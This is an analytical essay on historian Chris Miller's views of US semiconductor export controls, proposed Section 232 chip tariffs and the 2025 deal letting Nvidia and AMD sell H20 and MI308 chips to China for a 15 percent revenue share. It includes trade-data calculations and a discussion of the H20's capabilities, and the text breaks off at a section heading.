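# Chris Miller on US semiconductor tariffs and the Nvidia China revenue-share deal

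## Chips, export controls and tariffs up to early 2025

Chris Miller, a historian at Tufts University's Fletcher School, wrote *Chip War* (2022), a history of the semiconductor industry and of the governments that have tried to control it. In 2025 the second Trump administration prepared tariffs on imported semiconductors and let the chip designers Nvidia and AMD sell some AI chips to China in exchange for a share of the revenue. Miller commented on both policies, judging them by ideas about the industry that he had been setting out since 2022.

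Miller became interested in chips through his work on Russian history. When the book appeared, he had written several books on Soviet and Russian politics and also held posts at two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Foreign Policy Research Institute, according to The Wire China's *Chris Miller on the Past, Present and Future of the Chip War* (2022). In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The War Over the World's Most Critical Technology*, he said he had wanted to know why Russia failed at producing computing power even though it had brilliant scientists and had launched the first satellite. He found that a key reason was that it could never manufacture cutting-edge chips.

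*Chip War* is largely about chokepoints. An advanced chip passes through a long chain of steps, and at several of them one to three firms do nearly all the work. A government with authority over such a firm can cut off everyone further down the chain, and Miller treats that ability as a source of economic and military power. Squatrito, reviewing the book for *St. Antony's International Review*, names US design software, Nvidia's AI chips, a single Dutch toolmaker and Taiwan's factories as the main chokepoints. The book came out a few days before the Biden administration used several of these chokepoints against China in October 2022, as the interviewer notes in Noahpinion's *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*.

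### The supply chain, layer by layer

The chip supply chain starts with tools, the machines that deposit, etch and measure material at the scale of nanometers. Firms in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make the advanced ones. The hardest to copy is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the smallest features on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes it, and each one costs more than $100 million. Miller told Noahpinion that the real obstacle for an imitator is reliability. An EUV machine has hundreds of thousands of components, and if each failed just once a year, the machine would break down every couple of minutes.

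The next step is design, for which engineers use software from three firms, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. Two Californian companies, Nvidia and AMD, dominate the design of advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Both outsource fabrication to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced processors. TSMC designs no chips of its own. Miller attributes its lead to this specialization and to its volume, which gives its engineers more production runs on which to refine their methods.

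An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make HBM at scale. The parts are then connected and enclosed in a step called packaging, which is also concentrated in East Asia. A new processor factory in Arizona therefore does not give the United States a complete supply chain. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, asked in a conversation with Miller, ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, whether Washington also wanted memory and packaging at home or would rely on foreign suppliers.

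The layer above the hardware is cloud computing, the rental of processing power in data centers. Miller said in the same conversation that three providers dominate it outside China and parts of Southeast Asia. US companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in the top layer, AI models, but this is also where China comes closest to the US, with developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### Computing power and memory bandwidth

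Computing power and memory bandwidth limit what an AI chip can do well, and which matters more depends on the task. Computing power, measured in FLOPS, is the number of arithmetic operations a chip performs per second. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which it reads and writes its memory.

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, by running huge amounts of text through it. The chip handles thousands of words at a time, so each weight it fetches from memory serves many calculations, and arithmetic speed limits how fast training goes. Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the weights again for each token. Suppose the weights fill 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 2,000 gigabytes per second. Each pass takes a twentieth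 of a second, so a single user gets at most 20 tokens per second, even if the chip's arithmetic speed (FLOPS) doubles. Operators get more tokens from each pass by serving many users at once, but each user's conversation takes up its own memory.

A designer can therefore build a chip that is mediocre at training and very good at inference. Nvidia's H20, the chip at the center of the 2025 deal, is one example.

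Inference has also become more important. Newer models "reason" by generating long chains of intermediate text before they answer. On ChinaTalk, Heim gave the example of a model that used to reply in a second and now takes ten, during which nobody else can use those processors. Miller asked whether this changed the case for controls. If the concern is infrastructure that can run a million different applications, he suggested, the argument becomes more about a country's productivity and less about particular military uses. Heim answered that inference had joined training as a driver of progress, and that controls still mattered as long as both depended on computing power. Miller's question is harder to settle, because a policy aimed at productivity has no obvious stopping point.

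### How an export control works

An export control forbids selling a listed technology abroad, or to certain buyers, without an export license. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licenses. BIS keeps a list of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and a separate Entity List of foreign organizations that need a license to buy them. It can approve an application, refuse it, or attach conditions, such as limits on how the buyer uses the chips. For some destinations it applies a "presumption of denial", which means officials refuse applications by default but may still approve a particular case.

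US export controls reach chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan only because of the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that foreign firms produce with US technology. In October 2022, Miller told Good Authority, a political science site, that every advanced chipmaker needs certain tools that only US firms produce, so a US regulation on the use of those tools in effect applies worldwide. He added that this would remain true only as long as the US monopoly lasts.

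### The controls of 2022 to 2024

The United States began tightening controls on China's access to chip technology in 2018, when it started pressing the Dutch government to block the sale of an EUV machine to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. The first Trump administration also put individual Chinese firms, most notably Huawei, on the Entity List. On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration extended controls to the whole country, requiring a license to send advanced GPUs to any buyer in China and restricting chipmaking tools.

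Miller has emphasized different reasons for the export controls over time. Two weeks after the announcement, Miller (2022) gave mainly military reasons in *What Silicon Valley must sacrifice to curb China's exploitation of U.S. tech*. He wrote that Washington had tried for a decade to keep chips from Chinese firms with military ties while allowing sales to the rest, but US chips had still reached the Chinese military. He concluded that only a countrywide rule could work. He also told Noahpinion that officials were worried about Taiwan, and that Chinese firms such as the memory maker YMTC were advancing quickly with imported tools. Holding the controls back as a threat also seemed pointless to him after sanctions had failed to deter Russia from attacking Ukraine.

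By July 2025, Miller put AI first among the reasons for the export controls. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), he pointed to "scaling laws", the observed pattern that larger training runs produce more capable models. If the pattern held, whoever lacked advanced chips would fall behind in AI. In a passage that appears in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), Miller attributes this conclusion to the National Security Council and calls it "the real cause" of the 2022 controls.

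Heim gave a slightly different account on ChinaTalk, saying that discussions of export controls in 2022 "didn't really mention frontier AI", meaning the most capable general models, and that the subject came in a year later. But CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts that in September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, was calling for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies like AI. Scaling laws may have mattered more to a few officials than the published justifications indicate.

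The first rules covered only chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. Heim considered these just as effective as the originals and estimated that the mistake in the rules lost a year. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS switched to two other measures: total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic, and performance density, which divides that figure by the chip's area. Neither measure counted memory bandwidth, and Nvidia then designed the H20 with less computing power and fast memory.

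In December 2024 BIS banned unlicensed sales of HBM to China, including HBM from South Korean producers. Heim expected this to hurt running models more than training them, though he said he had not seen officials state that aim. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS left CXMT, the Chinese memory maker leading the country's efforts to develop HBM, off the Entity List, so it could still buy some US tools.

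The last Biden measure, the AI diffusion rule of January 15, 2025, sorted countries worldwide into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners could buy chips freely, most countries fell into a middle tier, and sales to China, Russia and other adversaries faced a presumption of denial. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Heim explained that sales to a middle-tier country would count toward a cap of roughly 50,000 H100 chips. Large cloud companies could exceed the cap if they passed security checks and kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Miller asked whether the rule was a major escalation or a natural extension of existing rules, and Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, thought it was a natural evolution. The H20 remained free of controls. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

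### Miller on the purpose of controls

Miller supported the 2022 controls but was wary of widening them. In the Noahpinion interview, he said US policy was in a "sweet spot" because the controls were probably slowing China at the cutting edge, while China still found it worthwhile to spend billions of dollars a year on US chips, which funded US firms. He thought controls on older technology would work less well because Chinese firms could already replace more of it.

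Miller also rejected the common objection that controls push China to build its own chip industry. He replied that this gets the chronology backward, because Beijing had pursued self-sufficiency since at least 2014. His reply is convincing about China's goal but less convincing about how much effort China put into reaching it. Miller said at the time that Chinese chip funding did not seem to have increased. Yet in mid-2025 he credited China's progress to a surge of investment in domestic manufacturing that began in 2023, the year after the controls.

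This later view comes from *The 'Chip War' under Trump* (Mak), a Politico interview that Tufts republished. In it, Miller still held that controls should concentrate on the most advanced semiconductors, which China wants and which he did not expect it to make in quantity over the next couple of years. The administration had just agreed to large chip deals with Gulf states, and some members of Congress feared that the hardware would end up in China. Miller thought the objection had some merit but pointed out that most customers use a data center remotely. A chip can stay where its license requires while a Chinese company uses it from elsewhere. Inspectors who count processors would miss this, so Heim preferred US cloud providers as gatekeepers because they can check who their customers are.

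Miller's AI Frontiers essay, published a month before the revenue-share deal, gives his fullest assessment of the export controls. He judged that the restrictions on chipmaking tools had worked best. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put Huawei's 2025 output at only 200,000 AI chips, while China had legally imported around a million downgraded Nvidia chips the year before. Outside China, Miller found one announced Huawei deal, for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government later retracted. Enforcement was much weaker, and a shell company had obtained more than 2 million chips for Huawei from TSMC. The controls had also not seriously slowed Chinese models. They may have made it harder to serve those models to many users, since DeepSeek had to restrict access to its R1 model. Even this was uncertain, because media reports suggested that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips might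 be sitting unused.

The hardware gap has persisted. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best.

### Section 232 and the other side of the border

Unlike export controls, tariffs apply to imports. The Trump administration's legal basis for chip tariffs is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (2025) describes the procedure. BIS, which also issues export licenses, investigates the imports, and the Commerce Secretary has 270 days to report. If the Secretary finds a threat, the president has 90 days to decide whether to agree and what to do, and another 15 days to implement any action. The president may also negotiate with the exporting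 countries, and must consider further steps if 180 days pass without an agreement.

Section 232 gives the president wide discretion. It does not define "national security", and it tells officials to consider the economic welfare of domestic industry. The text in OpenJurist's *19 USC 1862* also covers an article "and its derivatives", which matters because chips are often imported inside phones or servers. Presidents once used the power rarely, and mostly on oil. Donald Trump used it for steel and aluminum in 2018, and by late May 2025 his second administration had opened seven new investigations, including one into semiconductors. The courts have left this power in place. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a different law, on economic emergencies, does not authorize tariffs, but it observed that Section 232 does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority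 for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*.

The two instruments also differ in who bears the burden. An export control takes a sale away from a US company and denies the foreign buyer the product. A tariff leaves the product on the market at a higher price, and the importer, often a US company, pays the tariff first. Tariffs bring in revenue, while the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports and a statute bars BIS from charging fees for export licenses. TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so an Nvidia processor for a data center in Texas is an import that Washington can tax. The same processor sold to a customer in Shanghai may never enter the United States, but it still needs a US export license.

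## Miller's case against a broad chip tariff, from April 2025

In April 2025 the Commerce Department opened its Section 232 investigation into imported semiconductors, and in August President Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff. According to DQIndia's *Semiconductor tariffs would hurt the US economy!*, he wanted to raise US chip production and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, and companies that invested in the United States would likely be exempt.

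By then Miller had published three pieces against a broad chip tariff: one in the Financial Times in April, one in Barron's in June and a paper for the American Enterprise Institute in July. He wanted to limit chip tariffs to Chinese chips.

Miller's Financial Times article *What Would a US Tariff on Chips Look Like?* (2025) starts with the roughly $30 billion of chips that the United States records as imports each year, mostly from Southeast Asia. Miller doubted that a tariff would get buyers to switch to US-made chips, because companies have been moving packaging to Asia since the 1960s and little remains in the United States. He thought a tariff might even send more manufacturing abroad. A company that imports chips and puts them into cars or appliances in the United States could assemble the whole product overseas instead. It would still pay a tariff on the finished product, but its manufacturing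 costs would be low.

### An agreement with allies

In *Semiconductor Tariffs Will Be Costly. A Better Way to Deal With China*, published in Barron's, Miller proposed a semiconductor-only trade agreement between the United States and its allies as an alternative to a broad tariff. The members would lower trade barriers, invest more in the United States and act together against Chinese subsidies. Washington would guarantee Taiwan and South Korea tariff relief if they committed to expanding manufacturing in the United States. Miller therefore wanted to use Trump's tariff threat to get investment without having to collect the tariff.

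He treated China separately because US chip exports face no tariffs or other significant barriers in the main allied markets. China's subsidies are also far larger than those of other countries and work differently. Miller cited a study by the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development that found many governments help chip firms with research credits or investment incentives, while Chinese state funds buy stakes in such firms. A firm with a state fund as an owner can survive without making money. Chinese companies have become large producers of low-end and mid-range chips, and Miller wrote that Western and Taiwanese firms now fear that any new factory they build will be unprofitable.

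His example was silicon carbide chips, where Wolfspeed, a leading US producer, was losing money and preparing to file for bankruptcy. This fits his argument, but he did not estimate how much of Wolfspeed's trouble came from Chinese competition. Silicon carbide is also a small part of the market, and the subsidies have little to do with AI processors, which come mostly from Taiwan. Miller acknowledged that limits on trade with China could not solve the industry's "staggering reliance" on East Asian production. The investment commitments were his answer to that problem.

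The agreement would also align security rules. Washington restricts sales of chipmaking tools to China more tightly than Japan and the Netherlands do, so toolmakers in those countries have gained market share. If US manufacturers avoid cheap Chinese chips for security reasons, they have higher costs than European and Japanese competitors that buy them. Miller noted that US chip companies had already endorsed a sectoral agreement. Allied governments have less reason to support it, since their firms would lose cheap chips and some tool sales. They would probably join only if they believed Trump would otherwise impose the tariff.

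### Counting the chips inside devices

Miller's July 2025 paper, *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*, explains why recorded chip imports are so small. Customs officials record a phone from China as a phone and don't count the chips inside it separately, and most tariffs work the same way.

Miller estimated that about $50 billion worth of chips enter the United States inside other goods. He started with world chip sales of $627 billion in 2024 and assumed that the United States uses 25 percent of the world's chips, about its share of the world economy, which comes to $156 billion. From that he subtracted the chips the country makes, about 10 percent of the world's total, which he put at $68 billion, and the $40 billion of chip imports it records.

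Miller's calculation has two mistakes. It gives ten percent of $627 billion as $68 billion, when the correct figure is $62.7 billion, and it leaves out US chip exports, which were $44 billion in 2023 by the paper's own figures. Exported chips cannot supply US users unless they come back, and a chip that goes abroad for packaging and returns is counted twice, once as US production and once as an import.

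| Billions of dollars | As printed | With US production corrected | With exports also subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip use | 156 | 157 | 157 |
| Made in the US | 68 | 63 | 63 |
| Recorded imports | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Recorded exports | omitted | omitted | 44 |
| Net imports inside devices | 48 | 54 | 98 |

Correcting the figure for US production adds only a few billion dollars to the result, but subtracting exports nearly doubles it. Both corrections strengthen Miller's argument that a tariff on separately shipped chips would not apply to most of the foreign chips that Americans use.

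Even the corrected figure is rough, because Miller inferred the 25 percent for US use from the size of the economy, and each percentage point is worth about $6 billion. The 10 percent is a share of manufacturing capacity, so he had to assume that US-made chips are worth as much as the world average. A month earlier, in Barron's, he had put US consumption much higher, at "several hundred billion dollars" a year.

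The AI boom has since made the gap in the trade data much larger. The United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao's *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (2026). If chips made up even half the price of those units, about $72 billion of chips entered the country inside them in six months. Imports of chips shipped separately came to only $48.1 billion in all of 2025, according to *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026), a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank.

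### A round trip through Malaysia

Some chips in the import data come from US factories. Intel and Texas Instruments make most of their chips in the United States but package many of them in countries such as Malaysia, Costa Rica and the Philippines.

Suppose Texas Instruments makes a chip in the United States and sends it to Malaysia for packaging. The chip is worth $8 when it leaves, packaging adds $2, and it returns as a $10 import from Malaysia. A 25 percent tariff on the full value comes to $2.50, which is more than the $2 of work done abroad. A $10 chip made in Taiwan and packaged in Malaysia would pay the same $2.50. The tariff would therefore raise the price of the US-made chip without giving it any advantage over the Taiwanese one. Washington could exempt the $8 of US value, but then customs officials would have to trace where each chip was made.

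It is hard to tell how common this round trip is. In 2024 Malaysia imported $7.8 billion of chips from the United States, and the United States imported $9.6 billion from Malaysia. These figures are consistent with Miller's account, but some of the chips sent to Malaysia may have gone on to other countries. Miller says "many" US chip imports are US-made but doesn't estimate a share. His paper gives conflicting figures for the US share of Mexico's chip imports, 60 percent in the text and 5 percent in a chart.

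### Taxing the chips inside a device

A tariff on chips imported separately can also favor foreign assembly. Suppose a company in Ohio builds a medical device with $100 of imported chips. A 25 percent chip tariff costs it $25 per device. If the company moves assembly to Mexico, it pays the tariff on medical devices instead. If that is less than $25, the company saves money, even before counting lower wages. Miller pointed out that US manufacturers use almost all separately imported chips to build products such as cars, medical devices and aerospace equipment.

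Under a chip-content tariff, the company would pay the $25 wherever it assembled the device. It could no longer avoid the tariff by moving assembly abroad, although lower wages might still attract it to Mexico.

Miller recommended this kind of tariff only for chips made in China. He argued that Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Southeast Asian countries put no tariffs on chips, so the United States had no unfair barriers to respond to there. A China-only tariff would also cost US manufacturers less, because they could keep buying chips from other countries without paying it.

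The main difficulty is enforcement. CSIS's *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States' $3 Trillion AI Buildout* calls taxing products for the semiconductors inside them "immensely costly and a logistical nightmare". A modern car has 1,000 to 3,000 chips, according to ITIF's *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth*. Limiting the tariff to Chinese chips would reduce the tax but not necessarily the paperwork. Customs officials would still need to know whether a phone from Vietnam had a Chinese chip in it, and Miller did not explain how they would find out.

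### The case for a tariff

The administration's main concern is dependence on Taiwan. The United States makes only about a tenth of the world's chips, and almost all of the most advanced processors come from Taiwan, which China claims and could blockade. A blockade would cut off the supply for data centers, phones and weapons. New factories take years to build, so the United States would have to start before a crisis. Companies have little reason to do this on their own, because each saves money by buying from the best and cheapest factory while the whole country bears the risk. A tariff can give them a reason, and although it raises prices now, it could prevent a much larger loss later.

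Miller agreed with much of the administration's case. He wrote in Barron's that high tariffs "would certainly create this incentive" to build in the United States, though at "vast cost". In a 2026 interview with the Brazilian business site NeoFeed, he said China's threats to Taiwan were growing larger and more credible each year. He disagreed with the administration mainly about whether it should actually impose the tariff.

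Threatening a high tariff may be enough to bring new factories to the United States without raising chip prices for US buyers. Companies plan factories many years ahead, and if they think a high tariff is likely, they may invest in the country to secure an exemption. Miller's own proposal depends on the same threat, so he could not consistently ask Trump to rule out a tariff before allies had signed an agreement.

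### The US-Taiwan agreement

In January 2026 the administration reached a deal with Taiwan that resembles part of Miller's proposal. Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in US production of chips, energy and AI, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026), and the United States would cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that Taiwan would guarantee another $250 billion in credit for these companies.

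The deal also tied tariff relief to building factories in the US, according to the Commerce Department's fact sheet. While a Taiwanese company is building a US plant, it can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties. Once the plant is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company building a plant for 20,000 wafers a month could therefore import the equivalent of 50,000 a month duty-free during construction and 30,000 afterward. Because the limit is highest before the plant has produced anything, the policy depends on officials checking that construction is going ahead.

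This is close to the trade Miller had suggested for Taiwan and South Korea seven months earlier. But he also wanted zero tariffs on both sides and joint action by allies against Chinese subsidies, and a deal with Taiwan alone cannot bind Japan, South Korea or Europe.

The deal also supports the administration's claim that tariff threats bring investment, but less strongly than it would if the full $250 billion were new. TSMC had already pledged $100 billion of it, according to Stratfor's *U.S., Taiwan* (2026), so at most $150 billion was new. The tariff savings on chips imported separately are also small compared with the investment. The United States imported $11.9 billion of these chips from Taiwan in 2025, according to Automotive Logistics' *Taiwan to face lower tariffs and invest in US chip manufacturing*, and a 25 percent tariff on them would cost about $3 billion a year. Fear of a much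 higher rate or of a tariff on servers may have mattered more. TSMC also had other reasons to build in the United States, including demand for AI chips and a 35 percent US tax credit for investment in chip plants.

On December 4, 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which could bring the total there to $365 billion, according to Stimson (2026), in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*. Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on $265B Arizona Expansion* (2026), a local report on the same ceremony, gives $265 billion, which may leave out the new pledge. The White House also uses the higher figure and says the campus will include advanced packaging, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026). If TSMC builds those packaging plants, fewer US-made chips will need to go to Asia and back.

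Even so, Miller told NeoFeed that he expected most of TSMC's most advanced production to still be in Taiwan over the next decade, with the rest in the United States. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's target is compatible with that forecast. *US, Taiwan reach trade deal with lower tariffs* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that he wants to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, which would leave the majority in Taiwan.

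### What a broad tariff might cost

Miller warned that a broad tariff would make cars, medical devices and data centers more expensive, but he did not estimate the total cost in his three pieces. In June 2026, ITIF estimated that a 25 percent tariff on all separately shipped chips would reduce US economic output by 0.19 percent in the first year, or about $58 billion, and by a cumulative $1.6 trillion over ten years. At 50 percent, the first-year loss would be about $122 billion.

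ITIF's calculation starts from the $48.1 billion of chips imported in 2025 and an average existing tariff of 2.42 percent. Raising the rate to 25 percent adds about 22.6 percentage points, which ITIF treats as a 22.6 percent rise in the price of information and communications technology (ICT), such as computers and phones. It assumes that each 1 percent rise in price reduces purchases by 1.15 percent, so purchases fall by 26 percent, or $12.5 billion. ITIF divides this by the $396 billion stock of ICT equipment to get a 3.2 percent decline in the stock. It then assumes output falls by 0.06 percent for each 1 percent decline in the stock, so output falls by 0.19 percent.

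This probably overstates the loss from such a tariff. A 22.6 percent rise in the price of chips would not raise the price of a laptop by 22.6 percent, because chips are only part of its cost. ITIF also derived the $396 billion from equipment in manufacturing alone but applied the result to the whole economy. If the economy's full stock of ICT equipment were twice as large, the same $12.5 billion would be half as large a percentage decline, and the estimated loss would also halve. The model also omits any benefit from new US factories. But it covers only chips shipped separately, and ITIF expects a tariff on devices to cost substantially more.

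Data centers would be especially exposed to a tariff on devices. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that a 25 percent tariff on data center hardware would cost the US economy $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs (Stan 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). The group has a reason to favor a high estimate, since large technology companies would pay much of the tariff.

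### Broad tariffs still pending in December 2026

The administration has not yet imposed the broad tariff that Miller argued against. In January 2026 it put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips and exempted those for US data centers. The Commerce Department's review of that exemption was due on July 1, but the department had not published it by late August, according to Stan.

That month the administration was preparing a much wider tariff that could also cover servers, laptops and game consoles, according to Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops*. Companies might earn exemptions by investing in US chipmaking. The tariff would cover many of the chips that Miller found missing from the trade data, and it would weaken the incentive to assemble such devices abroad. But it would also tax servers with chips from Taiwan and other allies,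 while Miller wanted to tax only Chinese chips.

On September 2 Lutnick told CNBC that the policy would be "targeted", with relief for companies that manufacture in the United States and charges for those that produce elsewhere, according to *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* describes the same plan as a broad tariff. No such tariff had followed by early December. Trump had separately announced a 15 percent tariff in August on products made from polysilicon, a raw material for chips and solar panels.

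## August 2025: the 15 percent deal for the H20 and MI308

On April 9, 2025, while the Commerce Department was investigating chip imports, the administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China. The administration used an "is-informed" letter, which goes straight to the company and takes effect much faster than a new regulation, as Heim explained to Miller in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, recorded that August. According to Nvidia (2025), the official reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company warned investors of up to $5.5 billion in charges for unsold chips and purchase commitments. In May, Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion.

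In mid-July the administration reversed itself and said it would grant licenses. Heim said that some officials had presented the decision as part of the trade talks with China, while other officials and Beijing denied it. China had leverage, according to Gordon (2025) in the Fortune article *U.S.-China chip war*, because it had suspended exports of rare earths that US carmakers and defense firms need.

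On August 10, Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported for Bloomberg that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay 15 percent of their revenue from China sales of the H20 and MI308 in exchange for export licenses. The next day Trump said he had asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20 percent, and Huang had talked him down to 15. OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025) noted that he did not mention AMD. Trump compared the ban to a restrictive covenant, which limits what an owner may do with land, and said Nvidia should pay the country to be released from it.

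Nvidia still needed a license to sell the H20 in China, which it had not needed from October 2023 to April 2025. Heim pointed out that the government had granted licenses under the April requirement without lifting it. Officials could refuse the next application without writing a new rule, and Chinese buyers knew that.

### What the H20 can do

Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and said Huawei already made a similar chip. Miller asked Heim to check both claims against the numbers.

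Heim said the H20 has about one seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's H100 and one fourteenth of that of the generation after the H100. Its memory is much better, with six units of HBM to the H100's five. The H20 reads and writes 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.2 for Huawei's Ascend 910C. For a model with 100 gigabytes of weights, those speeds limit a single user to 40 tokens per second on the H20 and 32 on the 910C.

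This advantage is real but not huge, and Heim claimed it only for memory. Gordon writes that Huawei's chips "compare favorably" with the ones Nvidia sells in China. So Trump was partly right about quality, although Heim added that Huawei's chips overheat and have weaker software.

Heim thought quantity mattered far more. Analysts had projected sales of a million H20s, while Lutnick expected Huawei to make about 200,000 AI chips in 2025. If all of Huawei's chips were 910Cs, the H20s would have more than six times as much total memory bandwidth. A million H20s have only about as much computing power as 143,000 H100s. Sales on that scale would help much more with running models than with training them, though Heim noted that the two overlap, because developers now use text from reasoning models to train the next generation.

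Miller said selling a few thousand chips would be a "vastly different debate" from selling a million, and that the one thing he would ask for is fewer chips sold. A percentage fee gives the government a reason to allow more sales, since the Treasury collects more with every chip Nvidia sells.

### Making China dependent on US chips

Miller said both sides of the debate over chip sales to China want the United States to lead in AI and think it would lose political influence if other countries came to rely on Chinese models and cloud services. One side would keep that lead by restricting China's computing power, while the other would sell China enough chips to make it dependent on US technology. In Miller's view, the second strategy depends on facts that are hard to establish: how dependent China would let itself become, how dependent the United States could make it, and whether Washington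 could use that dependence later.

Lutnick had made the bluntest case for selling in July, when he told CNBC that the aim was to sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning US chips and the software that runs on them. Developers write programs for Nvidia chips with the company's CUDA software, and rewriting them for Huawei chips takes time and money. As more people use CUDA, more tools and trained engineers become available, which attracts still more users. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wanted to keep Huawei from building a "digital Belt and Road" in other countries, a reference to China's program of infrastructure projects abroad, and to keep Chinese technology from becoming the standard. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that US technology could become the world's standard and that every licensed sale would benefit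 the US economy, according to Capital Brief.

Each H20 that Alibaba buys could also mean one fewer order for Huawei, which needs orders to pay for better chips. Miller attributes TSMC's lead to its high volume, which supports this part of the case. Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had already fallen from 95 percent to 50. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, was skeptical. He said that if the controls had shrunk the whole market, Huawei could have gained share without coming close to replacing what Nvidia used to sell.

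Heim accepted that Chinese chip software would improve more slowly with fewer users. He doubted that H20 sales would hold back Chinese chipmaking much, because SMIC improves its processes on smartphone chips first and can then use them for AI chips. He also called building a semiconductor industry "an existential priority" for China. He said that if he ran the Chinese government, he would make sure Huawei sold every chip it could produce and let Nvidia fill the remaining demand. In that case, the H20 would add to China's computing power without taking orders from Huawei.

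Miller asked whether chips could create the same dependence as advanced lithography machines, which take about a decade to copy. Heim thought they could not. He saw the move away from CUDA as a one-time effort, like Google's switch to its own AI chips. He also drew a comparison with Volkswagen, which made a great deal of money in China without stopping the rise of the Chinese carmaker BYD.

Miller pressed him on what private companies would do. He suggested that an Alibaba manager whose job is to build a good data center might ignore Huawei's chips, whatever the state media said. Parts of the US military had once used Chinese drones because they had no American ones. Schneider agreed up to a point, since these firms report quarterly earnings and pay staff in stock options, but he said they also knew that Washington could stop the sales at any time. "We closed it," Heim added, and said the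 big Chinese cloud companies were already buying Huawei chips as a hedge.

This seems to me the weakest point in the case for selling. The April ban had just shown Chinese buyers the risk of depending on Nvidia. To use the leverage, Washington would have to threaten another cutoff. That might work well only once, because each threat gives those buyers another reason to pay to switch away from Nvidia.

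The revenue argument is stronger, though Schneider doubted that a $4 trillion company needed another $10 billion of sales to keep improving its chips. Heim also conceded that selling would do little harm if AI did not prove decisive within four or five years, because far better chips would have replaced the H20 by then. He opposed the sales because he could not rule out that AI would matter a great deal sooner. As an alternative, he again pointed to US cloud companies, which could already legally rent computing power to China, earn money from it and cut off a customer with military ties.

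### Beijing's cold reception

After the July reversal, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had security flaws, and officials warned companies against using it for government-related work. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster wrote that the H20 was not environmentally friendly, advanced, or safe.

Miller offered three explanations and thought all of them might be true, though he did not know how much weight to give each. China's security services may have been genuinely afraid, since Congress was debating a bill to require location tracking for advanced chips. People in the government or around Huawei may have wanted to steer buyers toward Huawei. Beijing may also have been pressing Nvidia to lobby Washington for more, possibly for HBM, which China had reportedly asked for in the trade talks.

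The third would have been the most serious for US policy. Heim said that in China's place he would ask for HBM before H20s, because the memory would let Huawei improve its own chips. Schneider warned against taking the criticism at face value. If China seemed not to want the H20, selling it would look like a smaller concession and be easier to defend in Washington.

Miller also doubted the technology writer Ben Thompson's argument that China would be less likely to attack Taiwan if it depended on chips made there. The argument had reached the administration and Congress. Miller replied that most of the advanced chips Taiwan sells to China go into phones and personal computers, and only a small portion are AI chips. He added that SMIC would not still be using its best production lines for "a whole lot of smartphone chips" if China's leaders believed they were in a race for human-level AI.

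His first point is stronger. SMIC's choice to make phone chips is harder to interpret, because Huawei also lacked memory and had trouble with packaging. If Huawei could not have turned more processors into working AI chips, the choice would be weak evidence of what Xi Jinping thinks of AI.

### Putting a price on a security rule

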